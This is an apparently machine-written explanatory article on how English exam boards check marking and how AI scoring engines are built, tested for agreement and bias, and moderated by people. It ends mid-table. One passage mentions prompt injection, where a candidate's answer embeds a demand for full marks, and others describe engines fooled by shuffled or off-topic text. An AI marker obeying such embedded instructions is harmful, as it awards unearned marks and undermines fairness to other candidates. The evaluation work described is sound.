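# Human moderation of AI marking in high-stakes examinations

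## How written exam answers are marked and checked

Automated marking uses software, called a scoring engine, to mark exam answers that candidates write themselves, from a single sentence to a full essay. Specialists call these written answers or constructed responses, to distinguish them from multiple-choice answers. Some exam authorities now let an engine give the marks that count and have people check only some of them. It is not at all clear that a partial check gives anyone real control over a system that marks millions of answers.

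Marking done entirely by people is the natural standard for judging AI marking moderated by people. It also relies on partial checks. Most answers are marked only once, by one examiner, with tests and samples used in place of a second opinion. England is a good example because its exams regulator, Ofqual, publishes a good deal about how examiners mark and does not permit AI to be the sole marker of a student's work.

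### What hangs on a mark

An exam is high-stakes when something important to the candidate depends on the result, such as a university place, a job or permission to graduate. In England the main ones are GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18, along with the shorter AS level. GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1, and grade 4 matters most because it gives access to further study, training and skilled jobs. According to the official statistics in *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), about a quarter of the GCSE grades that schools challenged in summer 2025 were grade 3s, which reflects the pressure to reach grade 4.

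Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, treats qualifications as a kind of currency. Students take a common test on the promise that employers and universities will accept the result. That promise affects which marking errors people tolerate, and Williamson cites the assessment researcher Newton, who notes that the public accepts random error more readily than bias. Unlike random error, which favours nobody in particular, bias looks like the favouritism that exams are meant to prevent.

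### Why written answers are hard to mark

How an answer is marked depends on the mark scheme (in the US, the rubric), which sets out the criteria for earning marks. For some questions the scheme gives one correct answer, and the marker checks for a match. For others it lists points that deserve credit, and the marker counts those the answer makes. Essays usually have a levels-based scheme, which describes several standards of work. The marker chooses the description that fits best, then an exact mark within that level's range. Two essays can earn the same mark, such as 25 out of 40, for quite different strengths.

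With a one-word answer, most of the thinking happens before marking starts. If the answer is "oxygen", senior examiners decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol will do, and a simple program can then mark it. With an essay, much of the judgement happens during marking, because the marker has to work out what the candidate means and how good it is. The freer the task, the more the answers vary and the harder it is to mark them consistently. Williamson notes that even a short question can be difficult to mark when a candidate writes something long or unexpected that does not match the mark scheme.

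### From mark scheme to mark

England's exam boards, the organisations that set and mark the exams, write new papers for each session and almost never test the questions on students first, so the mark scheme isn't used on real answers until after the exam. Most candidates write by hand, and the boards scan much of the work for marking on screen. According to *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), they typically split each script by question, so that one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question. The examiner does not know who the students are or which schools they attend.

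Most examiners are current or former teachers. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) gives their average experience as 20 years of teaching and 10 of examining. They still have to train for each paper. The central part of the training is standardisation. Examiners mark practice answers, at a meeting or online, and compare their marks with those of the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper. Standardisation also refines the mark scheme, for instance by deciding which synonyms to accept. Each examiner must then mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting.

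Once live marking begins, the boards test their examiners with answers whose marks they already know. Senior examiners choose these from students' answers beforehand, agree a "definitive" mark for each, and set a tolerance, which is how far an examiner's mark may differ from it. The marking system adds these answers, called seeds, to each examiner's queue. Examiners cannot tell seeds from other answers and do not see the definitive mark. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). The student who wrote the seed gets the definitive mark, whatever marks examiners give it. If an examiner's marks fall outside the tolerance, the board may give them guidance or stop them from marking, either permanently or until they are retrained. It may also re-mark the answers they have already marked or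 adjust the marks they gave.

A seed tests the marker but gives no direct evidence about the other nineteen answers in twenty. Results on seeds indicate how well those answers are marked only if the seeds resemble them. In an update of *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira list several ways seeds can mislead. Easy seeds would make markers look more accurate than they are. The definitive mark may be wrong, which is worth checking when most examiners agree on a different one. An examiner who sees the same seed twice may remember its mark.

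For long answers, some boards also have two examiners blind-mark a random sample. Under one approach, the student gets the higher of the two marks unless they differ by more than the tolerance. Under another, the second marker is always a senior examiner, whose mark stands. Boards use double marking far less than seeding. The 2017 data that Rhead and colleagues collected from four boards include about 198,000 double markings and some 16.2 million seed markings. Where examiners still work on paper, they send samples of their marking to a senior examiner, who checks them against the agreed standard. The board can then stop a marker whose work does not meet it and give the scripts to someone else.

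### The range of legitimate marks

Seeding treats one mark as correct, which is a simplification for essays. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, which covers AS and A levels, accepts that two trained examiners will often give the same answer different marks even when both judge reasonably and make no mistake. Ofqual defines a marking error as a mark that nobody could reasonably have awarded given the answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures. An examiner might make such an error by failing to mark a page, misapplying a rule, or being unreasonably harsh or generous. Otherwise the mark stands, even if a reviewer would have chosen a different one.

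In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues investigated why examiners disagree about marks. They recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language, and gave each group 100 scripts from the 2016 exams. Schools had already sent all these scripts back for review, so they were probably harder to mark than most. The researchers then asked each group to discuss 64 biology answers or 56 English answers, mostly ones the examiners had disagreed on, and explain the disagreement.

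Some disagreements between examiners came from errors, such as misapplying the scheme or misreading a word. More often there was real room for doubt about the mark. In biology, examiners usually struggled to work out what the candidate meant. In English, the problem was more often that the mark scheme did not define precisely enough what counted as good. For example, some candidates spell hard words correctly and easy ones wrongly, and a scheme that runs from simple spelling to complex spelling has no place for them. The biology scheme could also leave the mark unsettled. One answer about nitrogen mixed correct statements with others that contradicted them. An examiner who ignored the wrong statements could give it 6 marks, while another who penalised them gave about 2. The English examiners also admitted to taking shortcuts. One said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway."

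### Why most scripts get one marking

If reasonable examiners differ, two marks should on average be a better guide than one, but boards seldom have the time or staff to collect two. According to Ofqual, more than 1.3 million GCSE, AS and A level students in England produced over 17 million scripts in 2025, and examiners fulfilled about 73,000 contracts to mark them. Marking every script twice would take roughly double the labour in the same short period before results day. Williamson describes a process that aims for the best marking that time and money allow. A second examiner is unlikely to see a script unless a quality check selects it or the school asks for a review after the results. Schools asked for reviews of only 2.9% of the exam papers and coursework components that students entered in summer 2025.

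Single marking can also be defended statistically, because errors partly cancel when different examiners mark different questions. Suppose a paper has 16 questions, and the marks on each differ from the definitive mark with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of half a mark. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation for the whole paper is √(16 × 0.25) = 2 marks. It would be 8 marks if the error were the same on every question.

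Rhead and colleagues use this rule to calculate figures for whole papers from figures for single questions. The rule assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which they concede may not hold where one person has marked the whole script. A consistently severe examiner would mark all sixteen questions too severely. A scoring engine with a consistent fault would also repeat its error across questions, and it may mark every candidate in the country.

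### Moderation

Moderation means checking marks already given, usually on a sample, and then correcting either the marks or the process that produced them. English exam boards use the word more narrowly, for their checks on teachers' marking of coursework, but a senior examiner who inspects a sample of marked scripts does much the same work. In moderation, the checker decides whether a mark the examiner has already given should stand, whereas in seeding the boards fix the right mark before the examiner sees the answer. When an engine does the marking, people moderate it by marking or inspecting some of the answers it has already marked.

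### Three measures of agreement

Either kind of check yields two marks for the same answer. Over many answers, statisticians have several ways to express how close the two sets are, and three of them recur in the evidence on automated marking. The simplest is exact agreement, the share of answers to which both markers give the same mark:

exact agreement = answers with identical marks ÷ all answers

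It is easy to grasp but crude. A near miss counts as heavily as a wild one, and some matches come about by luck.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. Write O(i, j) for the number of answers to which the human gives mark i and the engine mark j. Write E(i, j) for the number that chance would put there if the two marked independently but kept their own totals. This second figure is the human's total for mark i, times the engine's total for mark j, divided by the number of answers. Then, adding up over every pair of marks:

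QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

The formula squares the difference between marks, so a two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) concerns averages only:

SMD = (engine's average mark − human's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

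A positive value means that the engine is the more generous of the two.

The measures can give different results, as this example shows. A human and an engine mark the same 100 answers out of 2, and each gives 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. Their marks differ on 20 answers, by one mark each in case A and by two marks each in case B.

| Human mark | A: engine gives 0 | A: engine gives 1 | A: engine gives 2 | B: engine gives 0 | B: engine gives 1 | B: engine gives 2 |
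|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Exact agreement is 80% in both cases, compared with 34% expected by chance. QWK compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If the marking were independent, each of the four cells that are one mark apart would contain 12 answers (30 × 40 ÷ 100), and each of the two cells that are two marks apart would contain 9 (30 × 30 ÷ 100). Weighting these counts by the squared gaps gives a total of 4 × 12 × 1 + 2 × 9 × 4 = 120. The observed total in case A is 20 × 1 = 20, so QWK is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83. In case B it is 20 × 4 = 80, so QWK is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33.

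The SMD can miss many wrong individual marks because it measures the difference between averages. It is zero in both cases, since all the averages are exactly 1, even though in case B the engine gave full marks to ten answers that the human gave zero, and zero to ten that the human gave full marks.

The SMD helps detect a different fault. Suppose the engine is again one mark out on 20 answers, but always too generous, giving one mark to 10 answers the human marked zero and two marks to 10 answers the human gave one. Exact agreement is still 80% and QWK is still 0.83, as in case A, but the SMD changes to about 0.26.

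### How far human markers agree

Human examiners agree closely on short factual questions and much less on long ones. The figures for England come mainly from seeds, which are answers that already have a definitive mark, so they record how often examiners gave that mark. In physics in 2015, examiners gave the definitive mark on about 2.08 million of 2.19 million seed markings and came within one mark on more than 99%. Delegates at an Ofqual symposium in 2016 heard a much lower figure for English, as reported in Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*.

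| What examiners marked | Exact agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions, England (2015) | 95% | Rhead and colleagues |
| English questions, England (2016 study) | 50% | Schools Week |
| Six-mark questions, international studies | 46–75% | Rhead and colleagues |
| Essays on a six-level scale, one study from 2000 | 59–63% | Rhead and colleagues |
| Reading and writing tasks on a nine-point scale, one study from 1997 | 55–72% | Rhead and colleagues |

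Part of the gap between physics and English comes from the number of marks on offer. Most physics questions carry six marks or fewer, and exact agreement falls steeply as the maximum mark rises, because examiners have more marks to differ over and must use more judgement. Comparing only six-mark questions is fairer. On these, examiners in seven subjects in England were broadly within the international range from 2013 to 2017, with geography near the bottom. In the international studies, markers were within one mark of each other on 87% to 98% of answers.

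The cancelling of errors helps make candidates' final grades more accurate. For the 2017 exams, Rhead and colleagues estimated that the chance of a candidate getting the grade that the definitive marks would have produced ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. The chance of getting that grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification. Candidates close to a grade boundary are most at risk of getting a different grade, because a single mark can move them across it. These estimates are strict because the boards record only one definitive mark per seed, so an examiner who gives another legitimate mark is counted as wrong.

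These data are now at least nine years old. In answer to a parliamentary question in 2025, Ofqual still cited its published research on marking consistency as confirmation that marking is generally good and comparable with that in other countries.

An engine that gives the same mark as a human on 60% of six-mark answers may therefore be doing as well as a second human would. But an agreement rate does not distinguish fair differences of judgement from outright errors. Two examiners who disagree over an essay may both be reasonable, while an engine may disagree because it has missed something that any competent reader would notice. A person has to read the answer to tell the two apart.

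## How a scoring engine produces a mark and how it is tested

A scoring engine turns an answer into numbers and calculates a mark from them. The method of calculation affects which errors the engine makes, whether anyone can explain them, and how much the mark reflects the examiners' judgement.

### One answer, five techniques

Suppose a science paper asks why a candle goes out when someone puts a jar over it. The mark scheme gives one mark for saying that burning needs oxygen and one for saying that the flame uses up the oxygen in the jar. A candidate writes, "The fire eats all the oxegen and it cant burn without it." An examiner would probably give both marks. The example is invented, but Williamson describes the five techniques below.

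The simplest engine applies fixed rules. A programmer working from the mark scheme might write one rule that looks for "oxygen" near a phrase such as "uses up" or "runs out", and another that looks for "burn" near "needs" or "without". Senior examiners have agreed to accept the spelling "oxegen". The candidate's answer matches the second rule but not the first, because nobody thought to include "eats", so it gets one mark out of two. Someone can easily find this fault and add the missing word. But rules work best for answers of a word or two, and the lists become unmanageable when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

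A second kind of engine measures properties of the answer, called features, and combines them in an equation. To find the weights in the equation, developers take answers that people have already marked and use regression, a statistical method that brings the equation's results as close as possible to the human marks. The result might be:

mark = 0.1 + 0.9 × (mentions oxygen) + 0.6 × (says what burning depends on) + 0.02 × (number of words)

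The first two features count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The candle answer has both and is 12 words long, so it scores 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.24 = 1.84, which rounds to 2. The word "eats" no longer affects the score, but length does. A candidate who mentions oxygen, explains nothing and writes 30 words scores 1.6, which also rounds to 2. Designers can leave length out, but the engine may then agree less with human markers. Real engines use many more features. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, extracted 108 from Estonian school essays.

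A neural network learns its own features instead of using ones chosen by people. It represents the words as lists of numbers and passes them through layers of calculation. During training, an algorithm compares the network's marks with human marks and adjusts the network's weights, perhaps millions of them, to reduce the difference. The output is typically a probability for each possible mark. For the candle answer, it might be 0.05 for zero, 0.25 for one and 0.70 for two, so the engine awards two marks. If the training answers included nothing like "eats all the oxygen", the result could easily be worse.

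A fine-tuned language model, often Google's BERT, reduces that problem. Its developer has already trained it to predict words in a very large body of text, so it represents "eats all" and "uses up" in similar ways. The engine's designers then train it further on marked answers, as they would an ordinary network.

The fifth technique, which needs no marked answers, is to send a general-purpose language model the question, the mark scheme, the candidate's answer and an instruction, known as a prompt. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used a two-sentence prompt that told the model to apply the mark scheme and return a whole number. Williamson points out that this does not build the mark scheme into the model. The model generates a likely continuation of the text, and its calculation is not guaranteed to follow the scheme. It can also generate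 a reason for the mark, but the reason may not reflect how it arrived at the number.

| Technique | Where human judgement enters | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Can an expert explain the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Writing the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Features and regression | Choosing features, marking the training answers | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | Marking the training answers | Yes | No |
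| Fine-tuned language model | Marking the training answers | Not necessarily | No |
| Prompted language model | Writing the mark scheme and prompt | Not necessarily | No |

Prompted models vary because they normally choose among likely continuations partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness but does not always remove it. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three UK universities. They set the temperature to zero and marked 165 assignments five times with each model. The marks hardly changed, but the share of assignments that stayed in the same degree class ranged from 87% to 99%.

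The prompted model has a practical advantage for school exams in England because it doesn't need to be trained on marked answers to each question. The boards write new questions for each session, so there are no marked answers until examiners have produced some.

### Confidence values

Many engines attach a confidence value to each mark, meant to show how likely the mark is to match a human's. An exam authority can then send answers with low confidence values to human markers. With a neural network, the simplest confidence value is the probability of the chosen mark, which is 0.70 for the candle answer. With a regression equation, developers can use the score's distance from the nearest rounding point. Scores of 1.84 and 1.52 both round to 2, but the mark is more certain for 1.84 because it is further from 1.5. Developers can also train a second model to predict when the engine and a human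 will disagree.

An engine's confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its marks agree with a human's. Of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should get the mark a human would give. If only 800 do, the engine is overconfident, and an authority that accepts all 1,000 marks without human review will accept 200 mismatches where it expected 100. To detect overconfidence, people have to mark some of the answers on which the engine is confident.

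Unusual answers are a particular danger because a network has to divide its probability among the available marks, even if the candidate has written a poem instead of an answer, and it may put most of it on one mark. Prompted models have a further problem, because their built-in probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which can differ a good deal from how likely the mark is to be right. Corsi and colleagues asked their three models to state their confidence, but found the replies too uninformative to include in the analysis.

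Agreement between models is not reliable evidence that their marks are accurate. In the same study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with about 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed least with the human markers.

### The acceptance tests of 2012

Before an engine marks real exams, its developers should compare its marks with human marks on answers they did not use in training. The best-known standards for this comparison come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who published them in 2012. (This is David Williamson, not the Joanna Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) There are three numerical tests:

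- The QWK between engine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers.
- The SMD should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

The evaluator repeats the comparisons for different groups of candidates, because an engine can look accurate overall while marking one group too harshly. The measures are standard. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study*, on the state's school tests, includes quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) among its evaluation metrics.

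In the previous section's worked example, the engine with scattered one-mark errors would pass the first and third tests. The one with two-mark errors would fail the first, and the one that always marked too high would fail the third.

A QWK of 0.70 is a modest standard. When two sets of marks have the same average and spread, QWK is close to the ordinary correlation, and a correlation of 0.70 means that one set accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.70² = 0.49). The comparison with human markers raises the standard where people agree closely. In Fox and colleagues' study, two examiners marking maths had a QWK of 0.84, so an engine would need at least 0.74. In English the examiners' QWK was only 0.65, which is below the 0.70 standard.

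Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed these thresholds for engines that check human marking or contribute a mark alongside a human's. They thought stricter ones might be advisable for an engine marking alone. In later guidance, the US testing organisation ETS sets no universal threshold and asks evaluators to justify one for each exam.

### Why passing is not enough

An engine can pass all three tests and still give marks for the wrong things. The candle equation gives full marks to a padded answer containing half the science, but if long answers are usually better, its marks will still agree well with the examiners' marks. The equation predicts those marks without measuring what examiners are looking for, and the prediction may fail once candidates learn that longer answers score higher. Williamson, Xi and Breyer warned that candidates who know a machine will mark their work are likely to write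 differently, so tests on answers written for human markers may mislead.

Corsi and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 2026 models. They measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, and reduced them to six broader measures. These measures and the university together accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks, but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging three models widens the gap by removing some noise, but the same factors still accounted for at least 32% of the variation in each model's marks. Sentence complexity helped to predict the machine marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones. This correlation does not show how the models arrived at their marks, but it suggests that they gave weight to something the human markers ignored.

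Averages can also hide large errors at both ends of the scale. All three models pulled marks towards around 61 out of 100. Where human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models typically put them about 3 marks apart. On average, the models gave 11.6 marks too many to work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work, which humans had marked at 70 or more.

These errors partly cancel out. Dividing Gemini's average error by the spread of human marks gives an SMD of about −0.12 at Cambridge and −0.11 at Nottingham, both within the 2012 limit. The model would still have failed the QWK test, with values of 0.48 and 0.38 respectively. An authority that monitored only average marks during live marking might have missed the problem.

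### Bias between groups of candidates

Officials often cite a study on bias by Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet that saw their June 2024 draft, they gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 13 to 18. Expert markers had already given each essay a mark from 1 to 6. The model received the same scoring guide, but no sample essays or information about ethnicity.

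GPT-4o marked every group the article compares more harshly than the human markers did, with an overall average of 2.8 against their 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human markers, a gap of 1.1 marks, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang considered the extra penalty fairly small but too large to ignore, and they could not explain it.

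Part of the explanation may be the same tendency to give middling marks. Asian American students had the highest average marks from the human markers, and GPT-4o almost never gave the top mark, awarding three sixes where the human markers had awarded 732. If an engine lowers the marks of the best essays most, the group that wrote more of those essays will lose the most, even if the engine treats equally good essays alike. But according to Williamson, Johnson and Zhang also found that the essay features associated with the model's predictions of ethnicity were associated with the unfair marking.

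Comparing essays of similar quality helps to separate these explanations. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) grouped essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, into the low, medium and high bands that ETS had given them. The model placed 66% of low-band essays by East Asian writers in the correct band, but only 48% of those by European writers. Of its 166 errors on the European essays, 164 were too generous. The model also marked East Asian writers more harshly in the high band, moving some of their essays down to the medium band. It may have been reacting to habits of sentence structure or organisation that the mark scheme does not penalise, though the study does not establish this.

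A model can infer a candidate's background without being given it. When GPT-4o gave a definite answer about writers' first-language background, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, according to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025). On some sets of essays, its marking error for non-native speakers was larger when it identified them correctly.

Other results are more reassuring. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) found relatively little bias by race or age in all but one of the models it compared, with gaps in error rates of up to 5% on two types of essay. Badola, Zhang and Li, in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, found that language models were poor at identifying writers' race, and that adding machine-written essays for under-represented groups to an engine's training data could reduce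 bias.

The direction of bias varies too. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater, an older ETS engine that uses measured features, tended to overmark TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and an experimental BERT engine favoured Asian Americans on a reading test. Exam authorities therefore need to test each engine on their own candidates.

### Nonsense, copied and off-topic answers

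Human markers notice at once when an essay makes no sense or answers a different question, but a scoring engine may fail to detect this because its training data contain few such essays. Researchers test for this weakness by shuffling the words of an answer, repeating a paragraph several times or submitting an essay on another topic.

More advanced engines can be easier to fool. In work by Lottridge and colleagues, cited by Williamson, BERT engines were more likely than an older feature-based engine to give undeserved marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense that used complex language on the right topic. Copying can also mislead an engine when candidates do not intend to fool it. One possible reason e-rater gave some Asian candidates overly high marks is that they had memorised well-constructed paragraphs, which human markers could see did not answer the question.

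There is less evidence on prompted models. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found that GPT-4 did not favour longer answers or answers written by GPT, and concluded that eloquent nonsense would not fool it. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that does not favour long answers could still fail to spot nonsense. Prompted models also face a new risk, prompt injection, in which a candidate's answer includes an instruction to the model, such as a demand for full marks. Karjus and colleagues included this risk in their evaluation of exam marking.

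One defence is a separate program that looks for very short answers, text copied from the question paper or signs that the answer is off topic. The program attaches a condition code to these answers, and the authority decides whether the code means a zero or a human check. This works only for the kinds of odd answer that someone has anticipated.

Developers can also alter ordinary answers and see whether the marks change as they should. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, set out several such tests and tried them on an engine built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Ten random typing errors should barely affect a mark for overall writing quality, while fifty should lower it. An essay's odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences, marked separately, should get similar marks. The engine was robust, and the consistency between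 half-essays, adjusted for their length, ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the tests also showed signs of unfairness between essay topics. An authority can run many of these checks without paying for more human marking.

### What newer models have changed

Much official caution is based on studies of models from 2023 and 2024. Ofqual's working paper, published in January 2026, cites several studies, including Johnson and Zhang's, that found language models impressive but not ready for high-stakes marking without careful checks. Newer models do better on at least some exam questions.

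The strongest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. They used 32,534 GCSE-style answers to 328 questions, and two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The models received no sample answers and ran on their lowest reasoning setting. The researchers calculated QWK for each question and gave more weight to questions with more marks.

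| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners (QWK) | Examiner with examiner (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose each examiner's mark is the true quality of the answer plus random error. Comparing two examiners involves two errors, but comparing an examiner with a perfect marker involves only one. If the correlation between examiners is 0.65, a perfect marker's correlation with either of them would be √0.65, or about 0.81. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.75 in English is higher than a second examiner's would be but lower than a perfect marker's.

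All three models pass the first two of the 2012 tests, but the English figure is based on 899 typed answers to only eight questions. The table shows the best model in each subject, chosen using the same answers it was tested on, so the results are slightly inflated. Most other models scored nearly as well, however. Some models also marked essays noticeably harshly, which the SMD test is designed to detect.

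Corsi and colleagues' results are much weaker, although they tested models from the same year. On 608 held-out assignments, the best QWK from any single model or combination was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, all of which fail the first test. The task was harder in some ways, since a marker had to place a whole assignment on a percentage scale using fairly general criteria. Fox and colleagues also chose answers across the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK. Each university assignment had only one official mark, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the human marking. Earlier studies of psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93.

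Changing the prompt affected accuracy but did not remove these weaknesses. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions with each model on a separate set of assignments. The choice of prompt changed Gemini's typical error by 3.3 marks, a third of a degree class, and the other models' by less. No version was best for every model or at every university. Supplying the full mark scheme helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Telling the models to stop bunching marks in the middle did not improve any of them either. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), a smaller study, found that language models agreed with a human marker more closely when marking directly than when they worked through a sequence of curriculum-based steps. Both results suggest that these models rely heavily on their original training, which makes it harder to say that they are applying a particular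 mark scheme.

Karjus and colleagues tested older models, from 2024 and early 2025, on 1,545 essays from trials of Estonia's national exams in 2024. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria. For each essay, the researchers added up the lower of the two human marks on every criterion, then the higher, and checked whether the model's total fell between these limits. It did for 46% to 68% of year 9 essays, depending on the model, and for 36% to 55% of year 12 essays. They describe this as comparable to human marking. That seems generous, since one model's totals fell outside a fairly wide range on almost two-thirds of the year 12 essays.

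The same model's error could also differ considerably between the two year groups. GPT-4.1 gave 1.7 marks too many out of 27 in year 9 and 4.7 too many in year 12. Telling it to mark the older students more strictly reduced the excess only to 4.3. For punctuation and spelling, regression on measured features came closer to the human marks than the language models did, partly because it could give fractions of a mark.

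The case against using language models as markers is weaker than it was in 2024, at least for questions with a tight mark scheme. But GPT-4o tended not to give top marks, and the 2026 models clearly treated first-class work in a similar way. Good results on one exam still don't reliably predict results on another.

### Reading handwriting

Most candidates in England write by hand, so an engine needs either a typed copy of the answer or a model that can process images. Older recognition software tends to confuse letters that look alike. Language models make errors that are harder to spot, because the models favour likely text. Williamson's examples include replacing an unusual word with a common one, correcting the candidate's mistakes and changing the order of information. A model might turn "oxegen" into "oxygen", which does no harm in the candle question but gives the candidate unearned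 marks in a spelling test. It might also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A person who checks the mark against the typed copy will miss the error, so checkers need to see the original handwriting.

About 15% of the answers in Fox and colleagues' study included handwriting or drawing, rising to 44% in maths, and the models still matched the examiners on these answers. But students had written on a screen that recorded their strokes, so the images were probably cleaner than scans of paper scripts. None of the English answers was handwritten. The study therefore provides little evidence on the marking of handwritten essays on paper.

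*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on 72 handwritten exam answers, with 291 separate judgements against the marking criteria. Two general-purpose models had QWKs of 0.60 and 0.51 without extra training. The best fine-tuned system reached 0.73, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.55. Part of that advantage is expected, because fine-tuning teaches a model one marking standard and the test then measures agreement with that standard. The sample is also very small compared with a national exam.

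### Models that change without notice

An acceptance test applies only to the version of the engine that was tested. Companies that provide language models over the internet update them, sometimes without telling users, so an engine that passed in March may give different marks in the summer exams. Corsi and colleagues advise institutions to repeat their checks whenever the underlying model changes and to keep monitoring in between.

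Exam authorities can reduce the risk by using a fixed, dated version of a model or by running one on their own computers. Karjus and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models for their research but thought a locally controlled model would probably be better for real exams. An authority could also borrow the idea of seeding by putting the same set of answers through the engine every day. If the marks shift by more than the engine's normal variation, something has changed. Even a fixed engine needs fresh checks, because the questions, the curriculum and the candidates change.

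## Where exam authorities use automated marking and what role people keep

An exam authority that is satisfied with its automated marking engine must still decide whether to use it for every mark, for most marks, or only to check human markers. The choice affects how many answers people read and what they can learn from them, since someone who reads only the difficult answers learns little about the rest.

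### Five arrangements

The International Test Commission, an association of testing specialists, and the Association of Test Publishers, a trade body, publish joint guidelines on technology-based assessment. The 2025 edition, as Williamson reports, lists five ways to divide the marking:

1. The engine gives every mark and nobody reviews them.
2. The engine gives every mark and people review some of them.
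3. The engine marks some answers and the authority routes the others to people.
4. A person and the engine both mark every answer.
5. People do all the marking.

The ITC/ATP guidelines on technology-based assessment are meant to inform users, not to lay down mandatory practices, according to the Association of Test Publishers' *Welcome to the ITC/ATP Technology Based Assessment Guidelines (TBA) Committee*. The association notes elsewhere that the chapter on automated scoring has an author from the industry, Sue Lottridge of Cambium Assessment. Cambium marks state tests in New Jersey.

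A reviewer checks a mark the engine has already given, whereas a person who receives a routed answer supplies the mark. Williamson sees different problems with reviewing and routing. If reviewers find a wrong mark and nobody can explain it, the authority may have to consider re-marking the whole exam. If someone can explain it, the authority could have people re-mark only the affected answers, but it would then be judging those candidates by slightly different criteria from everyone else. Routing has this drawback from the start, because some candidates get a human marker and others get an engine. The authority also has to check that its routing rule picks out the answers that need a human marker and works equally well for different groups of candidates.

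Exam authorities may use "review" to mean different things, such as an examiner rereading answers or a statistician monitoring the average marks for each question. Williamson leaves open whether the statistician's work should count as human review. Monitoring averages would miss errors that cancel out.

Two other designs do not fit neatly into the list. In one, people would review every mark the engine gives, which saves no labour but would teach researchers a good deal about the engine. In the other, the engine could mark one aspect of an answer, such as spelling, while a person marks another, such as the argument. Williamson is concerned that the engine and the person might both reward the same quality.

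### Combining a human mark and a machine mark

When a person and an engine both mark an answer, the authority needs a rule for turning two marks into one. Williamson, Xi and Breyer described three in the 2012 paper that set out the acceptance tests:

- **Engine as check.** The engine's mark serves only to test the human one. If the two are too far apart, a second person marks the answer.
- **Average.** The authority averages or adds the two marks, and may again call in a second person when they are far apart.
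- **Weighted composite.** A formula combines the two marks and gives each a chosen weight.

In a hypothetical example, an essay is marked out of 6. Under one scheme, a second person marks it if the human and machine marks differ by more than one. Another scheme combines the human and machine marks, with a weight of 70% on the human mark, and has no discrepancy rule.

| Method | Person gives 4, engine gives 5 | Person gives 2, engine gives 5 |
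|---|---|---|
| Engine as check | 4 | Second person marks the essay |
| Average | 4.5 | Second person marks the essay |
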